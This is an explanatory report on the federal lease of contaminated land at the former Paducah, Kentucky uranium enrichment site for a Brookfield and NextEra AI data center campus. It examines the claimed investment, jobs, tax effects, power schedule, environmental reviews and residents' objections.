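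The evidence on speed is mixed. Brookfield and its partners say that the existing power lines, water system, fiber and roads "significantly" shorten the time before work can begin. But the department took nearly 16 months to go from its first inquiry to a selection, and it still had to negotiate a lease, while a private landowner can sell without a public competition. Construction did not begin by the end of 2025, and the companies expect the first computers in 2028 at the earliest, after the department's original target.

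Federal land seems least helpful for permitting. Leasing it normally requires an environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act because the lease is a federal decision. A data center on private land may avoid that review if it needs no federal permit or money. Perkins Coie warned that developers would also have to comply with laws on historic preservation and hazardous waste cleanup, and said it saw no substantial exemptions in the department's terms. The firm called the extent of federal fast-tracking "a critical unanswered question".

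Most of the relief in Trump's permitting order applies to private land as well as federal land. He told agencies to create new exemptions from detailed environmental review, publish schedules for faster decisions on large projects, and consider a standard water permit for data centers. He told the EPA to ease its rules for projects on "Federal and non-Federal lands." One measure is more closely tied to the federal sites. Once the departments identify them, agencies are to assess ten years' worth of projects together for the effects of common construction work on endangered species. That could save time at Paducah, but neither the Energy Department nor the companies have said how much.

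A government site may also make it easier to build where neighbors object. Plumer (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* that officials were using federal land partly to overcome growing local opposition. Local governments generally cannot enforce zoning rules against the federal government on its own property, though a private tenant may have less protection. The department does not give overcoming opposition as a reason for choosing Paducah and instead emphasizes local support.

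The argument about China depends partly on whether the lease adds computing that the country would otherwise not have, or would get only later. It could do so if large sites with good power connections are as scarce as the department believes. If Brookfield would otherwise have built a similar campus on private land in another state, the lease would mainly change the location. Neither the department nor the companies have published an estimate of what would happen without the lease.

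### Computing power, priority access and security

The department has not announced that it will receive any of the campus's computing capacity. In April 2025, it asked companies whether they could share computing resources with researchers at the department or local universities, or give them credits for computing, but the July 2026 announcement does not mention such an arrangement. Perkins Coie found that none of the department's four requests to developers included a purchase of goods or services, so the government had not arranged to become a customer either.

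The department had additional aims at other sites. At Idaho, one objective was to support its own work in science, energy or national security, according to Holland & Knight. The department quoted its under secretary for science, Darío Gil, as saying that the Oak Ridge offer was "more than a ground lease" because companies could form partnerships with the national laboratories. Paducah has no national laboratory, so a research partnership would have to work at a distance.

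In his order, Trump told the Defense Department to lease its land for projects that would support its own energy, workforce and mission needs, but he set no similar condition for the Energy Department's sites.

The White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud companies and data center operators so that the military could use their computers first in a national emergency. The government could also seek such an agreement with an operator on private land. Nobody has announced one for Paducah. If Brookfield's tenants own the chips or hold exclusive rights to use them, the government would need their consent as well as Brookfield's.

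The clearest security benefit so far is that the department can control who holds the lease by checking for foreign influence, which an ordinary private landowner would have no duty to do. It is unclear whether the checks would cover companies that only rent computing time, which matters because the partners have not named any customers.

Protecting the computers and AI models from theft or sabotage would take further measures. The White House's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for data centers that handle military and intelligence work. The department has not said that Paducah would meet those standards or do such work. In July 2025, the department also cited an order on advanced nuclear reactors that required it to begin designating AI data centers at its sites as critical defense facilities where appropriate. It did not cite the order in its November request for Paducah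 and has not announced such a designation there.

When Walsh said in Paducah that projects like this would "keep our nation secure", he was therefore describing an indirect benefit, in which the country would be stronger because American companies had more computing power. The department could still ask for the lease to include a share of the computing, emergency access or stricter security, and it will have the most leverage before it signs.

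## What the companies and local leaders promise, and how firm it is

The companies and local leaders make a more concrete case for the campus than the federal government does. They expect it to bring $100 billion of private money, about 8,000 construction jobs, 600 permanent jobs and a great deal of tax revenue to a site that already has much of what heavy industry needs. NextEra's July release includes the usual legal warning for investors, which lists failure to proceed with projects under development as a risk.

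Support is strongest near the site. Craig Clymer, the judge executive who heads McCracken County's government, predicted "tremendous wealth" for the county, and Paducah's mayor, George Bray, called the investment a "generational opportunity". Greater Paducah Economic Development, which recruits employers to the area, quoted both in its *Paducah American Energy Hub Announcement* (2026). Tate (2026) reported in *Western Kentucky welcomes data centers in hopes they make up for coal losses* that people in the region's former coal country welcome data centers for the money they might bring.

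The two cooperatives emphasize the expected benefits to their members. Don Gulley, who runs Big Rivers, expects the project's infrastructure to make the grid more reliable and new power plants possible. Greg Grissom, who runs Jackson Purchase Energy, told the crowd at the announcement that the project had been "in the making for over a decade", according to *Storied site gains modern mission* in Kentucky Living, the magazine of the state's electric cooperatives. Grissom presumably meant the search for a new use for the site, since enrichment ended there in 2013. All the partners promise that existing customers' bills will not rise.

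State leaders are divided. WTVQ's *U.S. Department of Energy announces $100 billion data center investment* (2026) reports that Attorney General Russell Coleman, a Republican, joined the department in announcing the project. Two days later, James (2026) reported in *Republicans are applauding a massive Kentucky data center project* that Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, said he had been left out of the loop. Representative Barr said that state officials strongly supported the investment, but those officials apparently did not include the governor.

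### What the $100 billion covers

In the July release, NextEra Energy and its partners called Paducah a "$100 billion privately-funded project". But Bruce Flatt, Brookfield's chief executive, said in the same release that the site would be "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure". He seems to have meant that Paducah would take only part of the money.

Brookfield does have a plan of that size, but it is global. In November 2025 it launched a program to acquire up to $100 billion of AI infrastructure, including data centers, power supplies and computing equipment. The program centers on a fund that aimed to raise $10 billion from investors. Brookfield had commitments for half of that at the launch, including its own money and contributions from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund. The other $90 billion would come from co-investors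 and borrowing. The program was not built around Paducah. MarketBeat's (2025) summary of Brookfield's earnings call that month, for example, mentioned the new fund alongside a plan for 1 GW of fuel cells to power AI data centers.

If Flatt was referring to this program, the Paducah campus would cost Brookfield less than $100 billion, perhaps much less, because it would be odd for a global fund to put all its money into one site. But the department, the companies and Greater Paducah Economic Development all say the full sum is for Paducah, and the department gives the figure as "more than" $100 billion. The partners in the Paducah American Energy Hub mention only "billions of dollars in capital investment" in their FAQ.

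The $100 billion is plausible for Paducah alone if it includes the computers. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion would go to Nvidia for chips and related equipment. At those prices, a 1.8 GW campus would cost $90 billion to $108 billion, and someone may have calculated the $100 billion this way. But only 1.2 GW would reach the computers, and the same calculation with that figure gives $60 billion to $72 billion.

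The companies did not break down the total when they announced it, but Huang's figures suggest a rough split. Chips and related equipment for 1.8 GW would cost about $63 billion, and buildings, cooling, electrical systems and other equipment would take most of the rest. The power plants would be a small part of the total. NextEra's planned gas hub in southwestern Pennsylvania would cost $17 billion for 4.3 GW, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *NextEra Inks Final Deal, Gets $3.3B for 4.3-GW SWPA Gas Plant* (2026). At the same cost per gigawatt, the 2 GW at Paducah would cost about $8 billion, and the batteries might add a few billion.

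Much therefore depends on who buys the chips. Some AI companies rent a building with power and cooling and install their own computers, while others rent the computers too. If Brookfield's tenants brought their own, most of the $100 billion would come from them, and they have not publicly promised to spend it. Brookfield's share might then be in the tens of billions. The campus would still be a record for Kentucky by a wide margin. The battery factories that Ford and the Korean company SK On announced in 2021, which the state then called its largest economic development project ever, had a budget of $5.8 billion.

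Brookfield can raise very large sums, though the $100 billion announced for Paducah would stretch its resources. Brookfield (2025) reported a record $178 billion of deployable capital across the group in September 2025. Paducah would take 56% of that, and Brookfield raised much of the money for other purposes. Its asset manager raised another $25 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Echikson, 2026). At that pace, covering the $100 billion without debt would take a year of fundraising devoted entirely to Paducah. In practice Brookfield would borrow heavily, and lenders will want to know who the tenants are.

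### How many jobs, and for how long

The $100 billion investment works out to about $167 million for each of the 600 permanent jobs, or about $62 million if the $63 billion for chips is left out. The Ford and SK On factories were supposed to employ 5,000 people, or one for every $1.2 million. Data centers and gas plants need few workers once they are running, so the ratio is little help in judging whether the project makes commercial sense. But it does show that the size of the investment is a poor guide to how many local people would earn a living from it.

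In their FAQ, the partners attribute the 600 jobs to the data center and the power plants together, and describe them as "high-paying" without giving a wage. About 1,100 people worked at the enrichment plant when it closed, so the campus would replace roughly half of those jobs. The companies published no estimate of how many people other businesses might hire to serve the campus or its workers.

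The 8,000 construction jobs would matter more in the short run. McCracken County has about 68,000 residents, so that workforce would equal nearly an eighth of its population. Many of the workers would have to commute or move in temporarily, which would help hotels, restaurants and landlords but make it harder for others to find a place to rent. The companies have not explained whether 8,000 is the peak number on site or the total who would work there over time. Employing 8,000 people for five years would provide 40,000 years of work, while a peak of 8,000 lasting a few months could provide a small fraction of that.

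Such forecasts have recently gone wrong in Kentucky. Weaker demand for electric vehicles delayed one of Ford and SK On's two factories there. The other opened in 2025, but that December the companies laid off its roughly 1,600 workers, and Ford decided to convert the plant to make batteries for the grid and data centers. Demand for AI computing is much stronger now than demand for electric trucks was then. But the Paducah campus is also being planned several years before it would have customers, and the job figures assume that the whole campus is built.

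### What local governments could collect

Greater Paducah Economic Development compared the $100 billion with the assessed value of all existing property in Paducah and McCracken County, about $7 billion. The comparison suggests a tax base 15 times as large as today's. The real increase could be very large, but it will almost certainly be smaller than that. Clymer said that new revenue from property and employment would let the county "continue to reduce taxes while also increasing services".

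Federal land is exempt from property tax, and a lease would not change who owns it. But Kentucky generally taxes a business on its leasehold, its right to use the exempt property, at the rates other owners pay. State law makes an exception for federal property on which equivalent payments replace the tax. The value of a leasehold depends on what another company would pay to take it over, so if Brookfield paid the department full market rent, its right to use the bare land might be worth little.

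The buildings and equipment matter far more. If Brookfield owned the buildings, assessors could value them much like other private buildings. If the government owned them, only Brookfield's right to use them would be taxable, and that right would lose value as the lease neared its end. Kentucky also taxes business equipment, including computers, whoever owns it. AI chips lose value within a few years, so the tax base would shrink quickly unless the owners kept replacing them. NextEra's power plants may stand on private land nearby, where ordinary property tax rules would apply.

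At an illustrative combined local rate of 60 cents per $100, $10 billion of taxable property would bring in $60 million a year. The $10 billion is a tenth of the announced investment but would more than double the county's tax base.

Greater Paducah Economic Development singled out schools as beneficiaries, but lower state aid would offset part of their gain. When Kentucky calculates a school district's basic aid, it subtracts 30 cents for every $100 of taxable property in the district. An extra $10 billion in taxable property would therefore reduce the local district's state aid by up to $30 million a year, although the loss could not exceed the basic aid the district now receives. Any new tax revenue beyond the lost aid would be a net gain for the district.

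Local governments can also give up part of the revenue to attract a project. In a common Kentucky arrangement, a county or city issues industrial revenue bonds, takes title to the new property, and leases it back to the company. The property is then exempt from local property tax, and the company negotiates a smaller payment instead. Federal ownership of the land would complicate such a deal at Paducah but might not prevent it. Bruce Wilcox, who heads Greater Paducah Economic Development, said that state and community leaders had spent years "aligning tax policy" for an opportunity like this one. He did not say which taxes he meant or whether the campus would get a discount.

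The group also counted sales tax on the campus's electricity as a benefit to the county, but Kentucky's 6% sales tax goes to the state, and counties cannot add their own. The group may have meant a separate tax of up to 3% that school districts can place on utility bills. If the campus drew 1.5 GW on average and paid $50 per megawatt-hour, its annual bill would be about $657 million, and a 3% tax would raise nearly $20 million. Because this tax depends on electricity use, it would not fall as the chips aged.

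Taxes on wages would bring in less. Kentucky lets cities and counties tax pay earned within their borders. If 600 permanent employees earned $100,000 each, each percentage point of tax would raise $600,000 a year. Taxing a construction workforce of 8,000 would raise several million dollars a year, but only until the work ended.

The largest tax break is probably Kentucky's sales tax exemption for equipment in approved data centers. Lawmakers limited the exemption to the Louisville area in 2024 and extended it to the rest of the state in 2025. A 6% tax on $63 billion of chips and related equipment would come to almost $3.8 billion, not counting replacements. Supporters of such exemptions argue that the state gives up nothing real, because most other states offer them and the developer would otherwise go elsewhere. That argument is weaker than usual at Paducah because the department chose the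 location and Brookfield was competing for that site, though Brookfield could still have bid elsewhere.

A data center needs approval from the state's economic development finance authority to get the exemption. It is unclear whether Brookfield or a future tenant has applied. The authority works within the governor's economic development cabinet, so Beshear's complaint in July suggests that negotiations with the state had not gone far by then.

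### Can the campus open in 2028?

The companies expect the campus to open in 2028 and reach full size in 2032, according to Reuters' *NextEra, Brookfield plan US$100 billion data centre at U.S. uranium site* (2026). The Department of Energy expects construction to end in 2031, and neither side has explained the difference. The department may be using an earlier version of the plan or leaving out the last of the power plants.

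Brookfield should be able to put up the first buildings by 2028. Developers have recently built very large data centers quickly. At Abilene, Texas, OpenAI's partners were running the first computers little more than a year after breaking ground. Brookfield could also open the Paducah campus one building at a time. Kentucky Living describes a 600-acre data center campus, which would fit within the 785 acres the department offered.

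Brookfield still needs the lease, the environmental review and an approved power contract, and securing them may take longer than construction. Starting operations at the end of 2028 would give it 29 months from selection to secure all three and build the campus. That is feasible if the approvals come during 2027. Starting in January 2028 would require almost everything to go right from the first day.

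The first phase could be small. Brookfield could use the roughly 500 MW that the department expected from existing lines to open part of the campus before NextEra finished the larger grid upgrades. Greater Paducah Economic Development was more ambitious. It said a data center drawing about 1.8 GW would be operational by 2028 and leave the region 200 MW of spare power, but that spare power depends on gas plants scheduled for 2032 in the same announcement.

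### Can the gas plants be ready by 2032?

Getting the turbines is the hardest part of the schedule. Orders for large gas turbines exceed what the few manufacturers can make, and by 2025 some developers faced waits of five years or more. With a five-year wait, a turbine ordered on the day of the selection would arrive in mid-2031. NextEra would then need months to install, connect and test it. On those assumptions, 2032 is achievable, but finishing in 2031 would be very tight.

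NextEra is better placed than most buyers to get gas turbines. It agreed in January 2025 to develop gas plants with GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, and a customer of its size can reserve turbines well before it has settled every site. But according to Penrod, Ketchum said in October that NextEra had a pipeline of 30 to 40 hubs. Any turbine it reserved for Paducah could go to another hub that was ready sooner.

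NextEra expects to finish two of those hubs, the Japanese-backed ones in Texas and Pennsylvania, in 2032, the same completion date as Paducah. NextEra Energy (2026) announced on August 12 that it had signed definitive agreements for the two hubs, which released $3.3 billion for turbines and other equipment with long delivery times. Paducah's partners had only just begun to negotiate in August. Paducah's gas plants would be much smaller, though, at up to 2 GW compared with up to 10 GW for the other two hubs together, which would make up some of the lost time.

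Besides the turbine constraint, shortages of labor and construction contractors and permitting risks could slow gas projects, according to MarketBeat's (2026) summary of NextEra's April earnings call. In Paducah, the gas plants would need workers at the same time as the data center, in a fairly small labor market, and NextEra cannot complete its permit applications until it decides where to build the plants.

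The April call also offers limited evidence of how reliable NextEra's forecasts are. The company then expected definitive agreements for the Texas and Pennsylvania hubs in two to three months, and it announced them after a little less than four. The delay was short, but two governments were funding those hubs.

If the gas plants were late, Brookfield could still run the parts of the data center that the grid could supply. But the jobs and tax revenue tied to the full campus would arrive later, and the campus would rely on other power plants for longer.

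### Tenants, financing and turbine orders since July

Signing a tenant would do the most to make the $100 billion credible. Banks usually base construction loans for a data center on a long lease with a company that can clearly pay. Without a tenant, Brookfield would have to risk far more of its investors' money or build in small stages. The partners did not name a tenant in July, and it is unclear whether Brookfield has signed one since. Demand is strong enough that it may find one easily.

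The financing is equally uncertain. Brookfield's asset manager raised $25 billion between July and September, so investors still trust it with new money, but there is no sign in that total that any of it is for Kentucky. Brookfield's AI program is an obvious source, though the closest it has come to a public commitment is Flatt's remark about a "seed".

NextEra's $5.7 billion of initial turbine funding is for its three signed federal hubs, so it cannot be counted toward Paducah. *NextEra Energy Secures $5.7B for Federal Gas Hubs Serving AI Demand* (Jennifer L, 2026) places all three hubs outside Kentucky and puts their combined size at 16.5 GW. The first two account for up to 10 GW, which leaves at least 6.5 GW for the third. Paducah would have 2 GW of gas, or 4.6 GW including batteries, so it is almost certainly not the third hub.

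The partners seem to have worked together for some time. According to their FAQ, NextEra, the utilities and Brookfield formed a "strategic collaboration" to pursue the department's offer, so Brookfield did not have to find a power supplier after winning. Big Rivers says the campus had also moved past the initial stages by September, and a tenant would want the electricity supply settled before committing to the site.

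## Residents' objections and building on a contaminated site

Protect McCracken County, the best-organized group of objectors near the site, wants one independent environmental assessment covering the Brookfield campus and two planned uranium enrichment plants. All three would stand on or beside a Superfund site, meaning one on the federal government's priority list for cleanup. The group says it does not oppose development in general.

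General Matter, the California startup that leased 100 acres from the department in 2025, plans to build one of the enrichment plants. Global Laser Enrichment plans to build the other just across the fence and use lasers to recover more uranium-235 from material the old plant left behind.

### The case for a single assessment

Erica Moore started the group in May 2026 and on Memorial Day launched a petition for a moratorium on both enrichment projects until "an independent, cumulative environmental study" was complete. The petition gained more than 250 signatures in about two days, against a goal of 5,000, according to WKMS's *New McCracken County group calling for transparency on local nuclear developments* (2026). Moore suggested that the two companies split the study's cost with any AI developer that came to the area. The day before the department announced Brookfield's selection, she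 said the study should cover the data center too, because "nobody's doing it" (Niemeyer 2026, *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah’s former nuclear plant*).

The public record supports her on that point. Each project has its own review, or none yet.

| Project | Land | Known environmental review |
|---|---|---|
| Brookfield's data center | About 785 acres of department land (Parcel B) | Department excluded the lease from detailed study, May 2026 |
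| NextEra's gas plants and batteries | Not chosen as of July 2026 | None announced |
| General Matter's enrichment plant | About 100 acres of department land (Parcel A) | Environmental assessment, July 2026 |
| Global Laser Enrichment's plant | Former state wildlife land next to the site | Draft environmental impact statement for that project alone |

Each of these reviews could be accurate and still miss effects that build up across the projects. Drainage from one construction site might move polluted groundwater that the next reviewer assumes will stay in place. The projects would also share roads, a river and the same air, so nearby residents would experience their effects together, whichever agency approved each project.

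The group also wants someone other than the developers and the department to do the work. The Department of Energy's *Environmental Assessment for General Matter’s Site Preparation and Licensing Activities* (2026) discloses that General Matter prepared the assessment of its own project with help from the contractor Leidos. Federal law allows this, and the department directed and independently evaluated the assessment. But the department is also General Matter's landlord, is responsible for the cleanup, and enthusiastically promotes new industry at Paducah. Marley Rounds, a local musician, told the county planning commission in May that agencies meant to ask hard questions were often "cheerleading these projects".

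Secrecy has added to the distrust. Judge Executive Craig Clymer told WKMS that a nondisclosure agreement covered the county's incentives for Global Laser Enrichment. Joey Wray, who lives across from the site, said residents needed details before they could decide whether they were opposed.

The Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental legal group, has tried to get a broader review through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses enrichment plants. In May, the council and a Paducah resident petitioned for a hearing on the laser plant. The council wanted a "site-specific environmental review" (WKMS 2026, *Kentucky environmental group petitions for federal hearing on GLE's nuclear license request*). The petitioners also argued that General Matter's plans required a cumulative analysis and that the site needed a stricter earthquake study because it is near the New Madrid fault zone.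 A ruling went against them, and the council was appealing by August (WKMS 2026, *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process*). Even a successful appeal would not by itself force a study of the data center.

Some of the objections apply mainly to the enrichment plants. One resident warned the planning commission about radiation and pointed to Kentucky's high cancer rates. A data center handles no uranium, and statewide cancer rates are weak evidence about one site, especially in a state where so many people smoke. The narrower concern with Brookfield's campus is that construction might disturb existing contamination.

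### What is in the ground

Decades of enrichment contaminated soil, groundwater and surface water, according to the Department of Energy's *Paducah Cleanup Strategy*. The site was added to the Superfund list in 1994.

The main groundwater pollutants are trichloroethylene (TCE), a degreasing solvent, and technetium-99, a radioactive metal that arrived in uranium recycled from reactors. TCE can cause cancer. It is heavier than water, so spilled TCE sinks through an aquifer, collects in pockets and dissolves slowly over decades. Technetium-99 dissolves easily, travels with the water and has a half-life of more than 200,000 years.

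Much of the TCE came from around a building where workers cleaned equipment. Kentucky regulators, commenting in the Department of Energy's *Remedial Investigation Report for the Waste Area Grouping 6* (1999), called that area a source of contamination that increased the risks to workers on the site and people beyond it. By then the department had found both pollutants in private wells north of the plant, begun supplying neighbors with municipal water, and started pumping out and treating groundwater.

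It is unclear how much of the land on offer lies over polluted groundwater. The groundwater generally flows north toward the Ohio River. The 785 acres are on the western side of the site, so most of the tract is probably beside the pollution rather than in its path. But one of the main plumes leaves the plant near its northwest corner, and a smaller one lies under the southwest, so parts of the tract could sit above a plume or close to its edge. The department could settle this for residents with a map showing both the proposed buildings and the plumes.

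The department expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, the Associated Press reported through ABC News. If the campus opened in 2028, it would operate alongside the cleanup for 37 years. The department also has yet to make some important cleanup decisions, and Brookfield could start construction before they are made. The department calls its strategy "Decision 2029", and in January 2026 it described digging a trench 250 feet long and 13 feet deep to collect geological data for those decisions (Department of Energy, *Investigation Yields Critical Data for Paducah Site Cleanup Decisions*).

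*‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’* (Salley, 2026) reported two problems of this kind at Portsmouth, the sister site in Ohio. Ohio's environmental regulator warned that pumping near the planned data center could draw TCE plumes beyond the site. The department also told the developer that government air monitors and six groundwater wells stood on the developer's land and needed its permission to stay. The geology and land arrangements differ at Paducah, so these problems may not recur there, but both are good reasons to settle pumping limits and access for cleanup crews before construction.

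The department's strongest answer is that a new tenant would not release it from its cleanup duties. It does this work under an agreement with the EPA and Kentucky, and both regulators comment on its plans.

### The soil that left General Matter's land

Construction on leased land at the site has already raised concerns about where soil is taken. In June 2026, Kentucky's environmental agency told the EPA that someone had seen trucks carrying soil from General Matter's parcel to private property nearby. An EPA employee later wrote that the agency "did not anticipate" that soil from the parcel would go to a residential property. *New concerns, questions over soil transfer at DOE Paducah Site* (Faulkner, Watkins and Lionberger, 2026) reports that the parcel is restricted to industrial use.

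In an August 28 release, the McCracken County Fiscal Court (2026) promised transparency and said the soil was "deemed safe for removal". It also cautioned residents not to treat concerns as confirmed findings before anyone had reviewed the records.

The department evaluated the risk further and found no unacceptable risk to people who might live or spend leisure time on such soil. Faulkner and colleagues reported in October that the EPA had reviewed that work and agreed. But the EPA heard about the transfer from another agency, after trucks had begun moving the soil. Residents can therefore doubt that anyone was controlling where the soil went, even if they accept that it was safe.

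Brookfield would probably have to move far more earth than General Matter, since its tract is nearly eight times as large. The department could require Brookfield to get approval before any soil leaves the site.

### Which reviews the law requires

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, the department can approve a routine type of action through a categorical exclusion, without a detailed study. If it is unsure whether the effects would be significant, it can write an environmental assessment. If the effects would be significant, it must prepare a full environmental impact statement.

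The Department of Energy chose a categorical exclusion for the lease. Its *CX-270971* (2026), dated May 4, covers the lease of about 785 acres at Paducah. The acreage matches that of the land the department had offered to data center developers, so this is almost certainly the same tract. The department therefore completed its review of the lease nearly three months before it announced the tenant. A week before the May 4 document, it had prepared a separate checklist for leasing another 188 acres at the site (Department of Energy, *CX-270955*).

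The best argument for the exclusion is that signing a lease disturbs no soil. But the department knew what it wanted on the land, and its long-standing exclusion for property transfers applies only if the foreseeable uses would not significantly change the land's environmental impact. A 1.8 GW campus would plainly change the impact of land now used largely for recreation, so if the department relied on that exclusion, it must have treated construction as a separate, later decision.

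General Matter signed its lease first and then had to inspect the site and, if necessary, take samples, according to the Department of Energy (2025). The department issued the environmental assessment of the enrichment plant about a year later. General Matter was already moving soil by then, presumably under an earlier approval. If Brookfield's project follows the same order, residents will see the main study only after the department has committed to a tenant.

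Federal law allows one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an impact statement, with extensions. An assessment that began in early 2027 could still allow a 2028 opening, but an impact statement would probably delay it past that year. The partners have not said which review they expect.

The department probably does not have to study all the projects together. Federal rules once required agencies to consider the cumulative effects of separate projects, but the White House withdrew those rules in 2025. That May, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about a Utah railway that an agency could limit its review to the project before it. Residents have a somewhat better argument at Paducah, because the department is leasing land to both General Matter and Brookfield, whereas the agency in the railway case had no authority over the other projects. The department could still choose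 to do a combined study, and it already prepares site-wide impact statements for some of its laboratories and weapons plants.

The department plans to lease the land under the Hall Amendment, a 1993 provision for sites that are closing. Because the site is on the Superfund list, the department must first ask the EPA to agree that the land's condition and the lease terms are consistent with safety and with protecting health and the environment. If the EPA does not respond within 60 days, the department may sign the lease anyway.

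For General Matter's parcel, the department assembled records, inspections, samples and a risk evaluation. Its *Transmittal of the Leasing Data Package for Leasing Parcel A* lists comments that the EPA and Kentucky sent in June 2025. The resulting package limited the land to industrial use and restricted groundwater use. It is unclear whether the department has asked for the EPA's agreement on Brookfield's tract. That request would be a good time to set rules for soil and wells, because the EPA can still object to the lease terms.

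NextEra's gas plants need state permits wherever they stand:

- An air permit from Kentucky's Division for Air Quality. A plant this large must use the best available pollution controls and show, with computer modeling, that it would not push the air past federal health limits. NextEra must have the permit before it starts building the generating units.
- Water permits from the Division of Water, one to take water from a river or well and another to discharge wastewater.
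- Probably a certificate from the state's siting board, which reviews noise, traffic and distance from homes for power plants whose prices the state does not regulate.

It is unclear whether NextEra has applied for any of them. If the plants are built on private land, the federal review may not cover them directly unless they need a federal permit, such as one to fill wetlands.

The air permit would meet part of the residents' demand, because the modeling has to include pollution from other large sources nearby, including the Tennessee Valley Authority's coal-fired Shawnee plant, just north of the old enrichment plant.

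### Water, noise and air

The partners estimate that the campus will use less than five million gallons of water a day, which is under 20% of the 30 million the old plant was designed to use. The plant actually used 26 million, according to Niemeyer (2026) in *Data centers need massive power*, and five million is still only 19% of that. But the plant no longer runs, so nearly all of the five million gallons would be new demand.

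The partners' estimate of water use seems low. A data center with closed-loop cooling could use very little water, as they claim, so most of the demand would come from the gas plants. Researchers at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimate that efficient gas plants with cooling towers typically consume about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. At full output, 2 GW of such plants would generate 48,000 megawatt-hours a day and consume about 9.6 million gallons, nearly twice the partners' limit.

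NextEra could stay under five million gallons by cooling some units with air or by using simpler turbines that make no steam, though either would make the plants somewhat less efficient. It could also run the plants at about half capacity, but then they could not meet the campus's full power demand. The partners have not said which option they intend, and NextEra is still studying where to get the water.

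The Ohio River could easily supply either amount. Even 10 million gallons a day would be about 0.1% of the lowest flow the partners cite. Wells would be a bigger concern, because pumping near the site could move the plumes.

In their FAQ, the partners in the Paducah American Energy Hub acknowledge that the gas plants and the data center's cooling equipment would make noise during normal operation, but they give no decibel figures. They promise to model the sound before construction, test and monitor it afterward, and obey local noise ordinances. The last promise protects neighbors only if the county has a measurable limit that it can enforce on a federal tenant.

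The FAQ contains no estimate of air emissions. If the gas plants were efficient and ran at 80% of capacity, they would emit roughly five million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, about as much as 1.1 million cars. Even with modern controls, they would also emit several hundred tons of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Many data centers also keep diesel generators for emergencies, a concern that residents of Hancock County raised about the data center planned there. The Paducah partners have not specified what backup they would use beyond batteries.

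### Local officials and the November election

Paducah's mayor, George Bray, told Niemeyer in July that an independent study was not "really in the cards". He said that the federal government controls the site and that it was unclear who would pay for a study or choose the firm. He promised to be open with the public and thought local regulation and oversight could still protect residents. He also described the projects as "a train going downhill", with the department choosing the partners.

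Bray is right that the county cannot force the department to commission a study, but his other objections are easier to answer. Moore had already proposed that the companies pay for it, and the county, the state and the department could choose a firm jointly. Bray's confidence in local regulation is hard to reconcile with his own account of federal control, which also limits what the county can regulate on the site. The county would have more power over gas plants on private land.

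Supporters can also argue that a data center has to go somewhere, and that an old industrial site is better than a farm. Mike Baker, who recruits industry to Hancock County, made that argument for the former aluminum mill there. In Mason County, residents have fought a plan to rezone more than 2,000 acres of farmland for a data center. Reusing the Paducah site would spare such farmland, although only a careful review can determine which parts of a contaminated site are suitable.

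Residents have had few chances to discuss the campus itself. Nearly a dozen people spoke against the enrichment projects at the planning commission's special meeting in May. The commissioners did not respond, and they could not take up the moratorium because the meeting's agenda was fixed. In June, the city and county held two meetings on nuclear energy to help the area qualify as "nuclear-ready" under state law. About 200 people attended the first, according to West Kentucky Star's *Around 200 turned out for the first of two public meetings*.

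Both meetings came before the department selected Brookfield. The partners have since promised public meetings, but it is unclear whether they have held any. General Matter scheduled an open house about its own project for October 21. It is unclear whether the county has adopted any rules specifically for data centers. Governor Beshear's office has asked the department for briefings on the campus's environmental impact and other matters, according to LandGate, a company that sells land data.

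Clymer was re-elected judge executive on November 3, beating Bray by 12,677 votes to 7,558, according to West Kentucky Star's *Clymer re-elected as McCracken Judge-executive over Bray*. The result is poor evidence of what voters think of the campus, because both leading candidates had welcomed it. Clymer had earlier answered an online petition against data centers with the words "I'm fully supportive of AI." Danielle Guminski, a nurse practitioner, entered the race over the summer as a write-in candidate, according to Operle (2026) in *2026 McCracken County Judge-Executive general election*.

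## What the lease would settle

As of early December 2026, neither the department nor Brookfield appears to have announced a signed lease for the Paducah campus, and neither has published a draft, the rent or the length of the lease. The last clear statement came in late August, when a spokesperson said the department was still working to complete and sign the leases at Paducah and Portsmouth.

The department's silence since then suggests that the talks are continuing, because it publicized a much smaller lease at the same site. *Energy Department Turns Liabilities Into Assets* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025) announced on August 5, 2025 that the department had leased 100 acres to General Matter, the enrichment startup. *General Matter, Inc. Site Preparation (Parcel A)* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026), from April, says the department "has executed a lease agreement" with the company. *Categorical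 Exclusion Determination Form* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026), from May, says only that the department "plans to lease" the 785 acres it had offered to data center developers. That form predates Brookfield's selection, though, so it does not show how far the talks have gone.

General Matter's lease gives some idea of how long Brookfield's might take. The department notified the EPA and Kentucky of a possible lease on March 20, 2025, sent them a file on the land's condition on June 24, and announced the signing about six weeks later. The whole process took about four and a half months. The department's cleanup agreement with the two regulators requires at least 90 days' notice before it sells or transfers any of the site, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Four and a half months from Brookfield's selection is mid-December 2026, and a lease for a tract nearly eight times as large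 could easily take longer, so the lack of a lease in early December is not a sign of trouble.

Brookfield could also sign a lease without committing to build. At Idaho National Laboratory, the department planned a lease in stages, according to Holland & Knight. Before starting construction, the tenant would obtain permits and financing, finish the design and order equipment with long delivery times. If the Paducah lease has the same structure, Brookfield could hold the land for a year or more and then decide not to build. The department could guard against that by requiring the tenant to return the land if it had not secured both power and financing by a set date.

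### Why the department would keep the land

Contamination makes it harder to sell the land than to lease it. Under the Superfund law, a federal agency that sells land where hazardous substances were stored or released must normally promise in the deed that it has finished the necessary cleanup. The department expects the Paducah cleanup to last until 2065. It could sell a clean parcel sooner, and the EPA and the governor can together approve an early sale of a polluted one. But Congress exempted leases of any length from the promise. Remaining the owner also makes it easier for the department to keep its monitoring wells and bring in cleanup crews.

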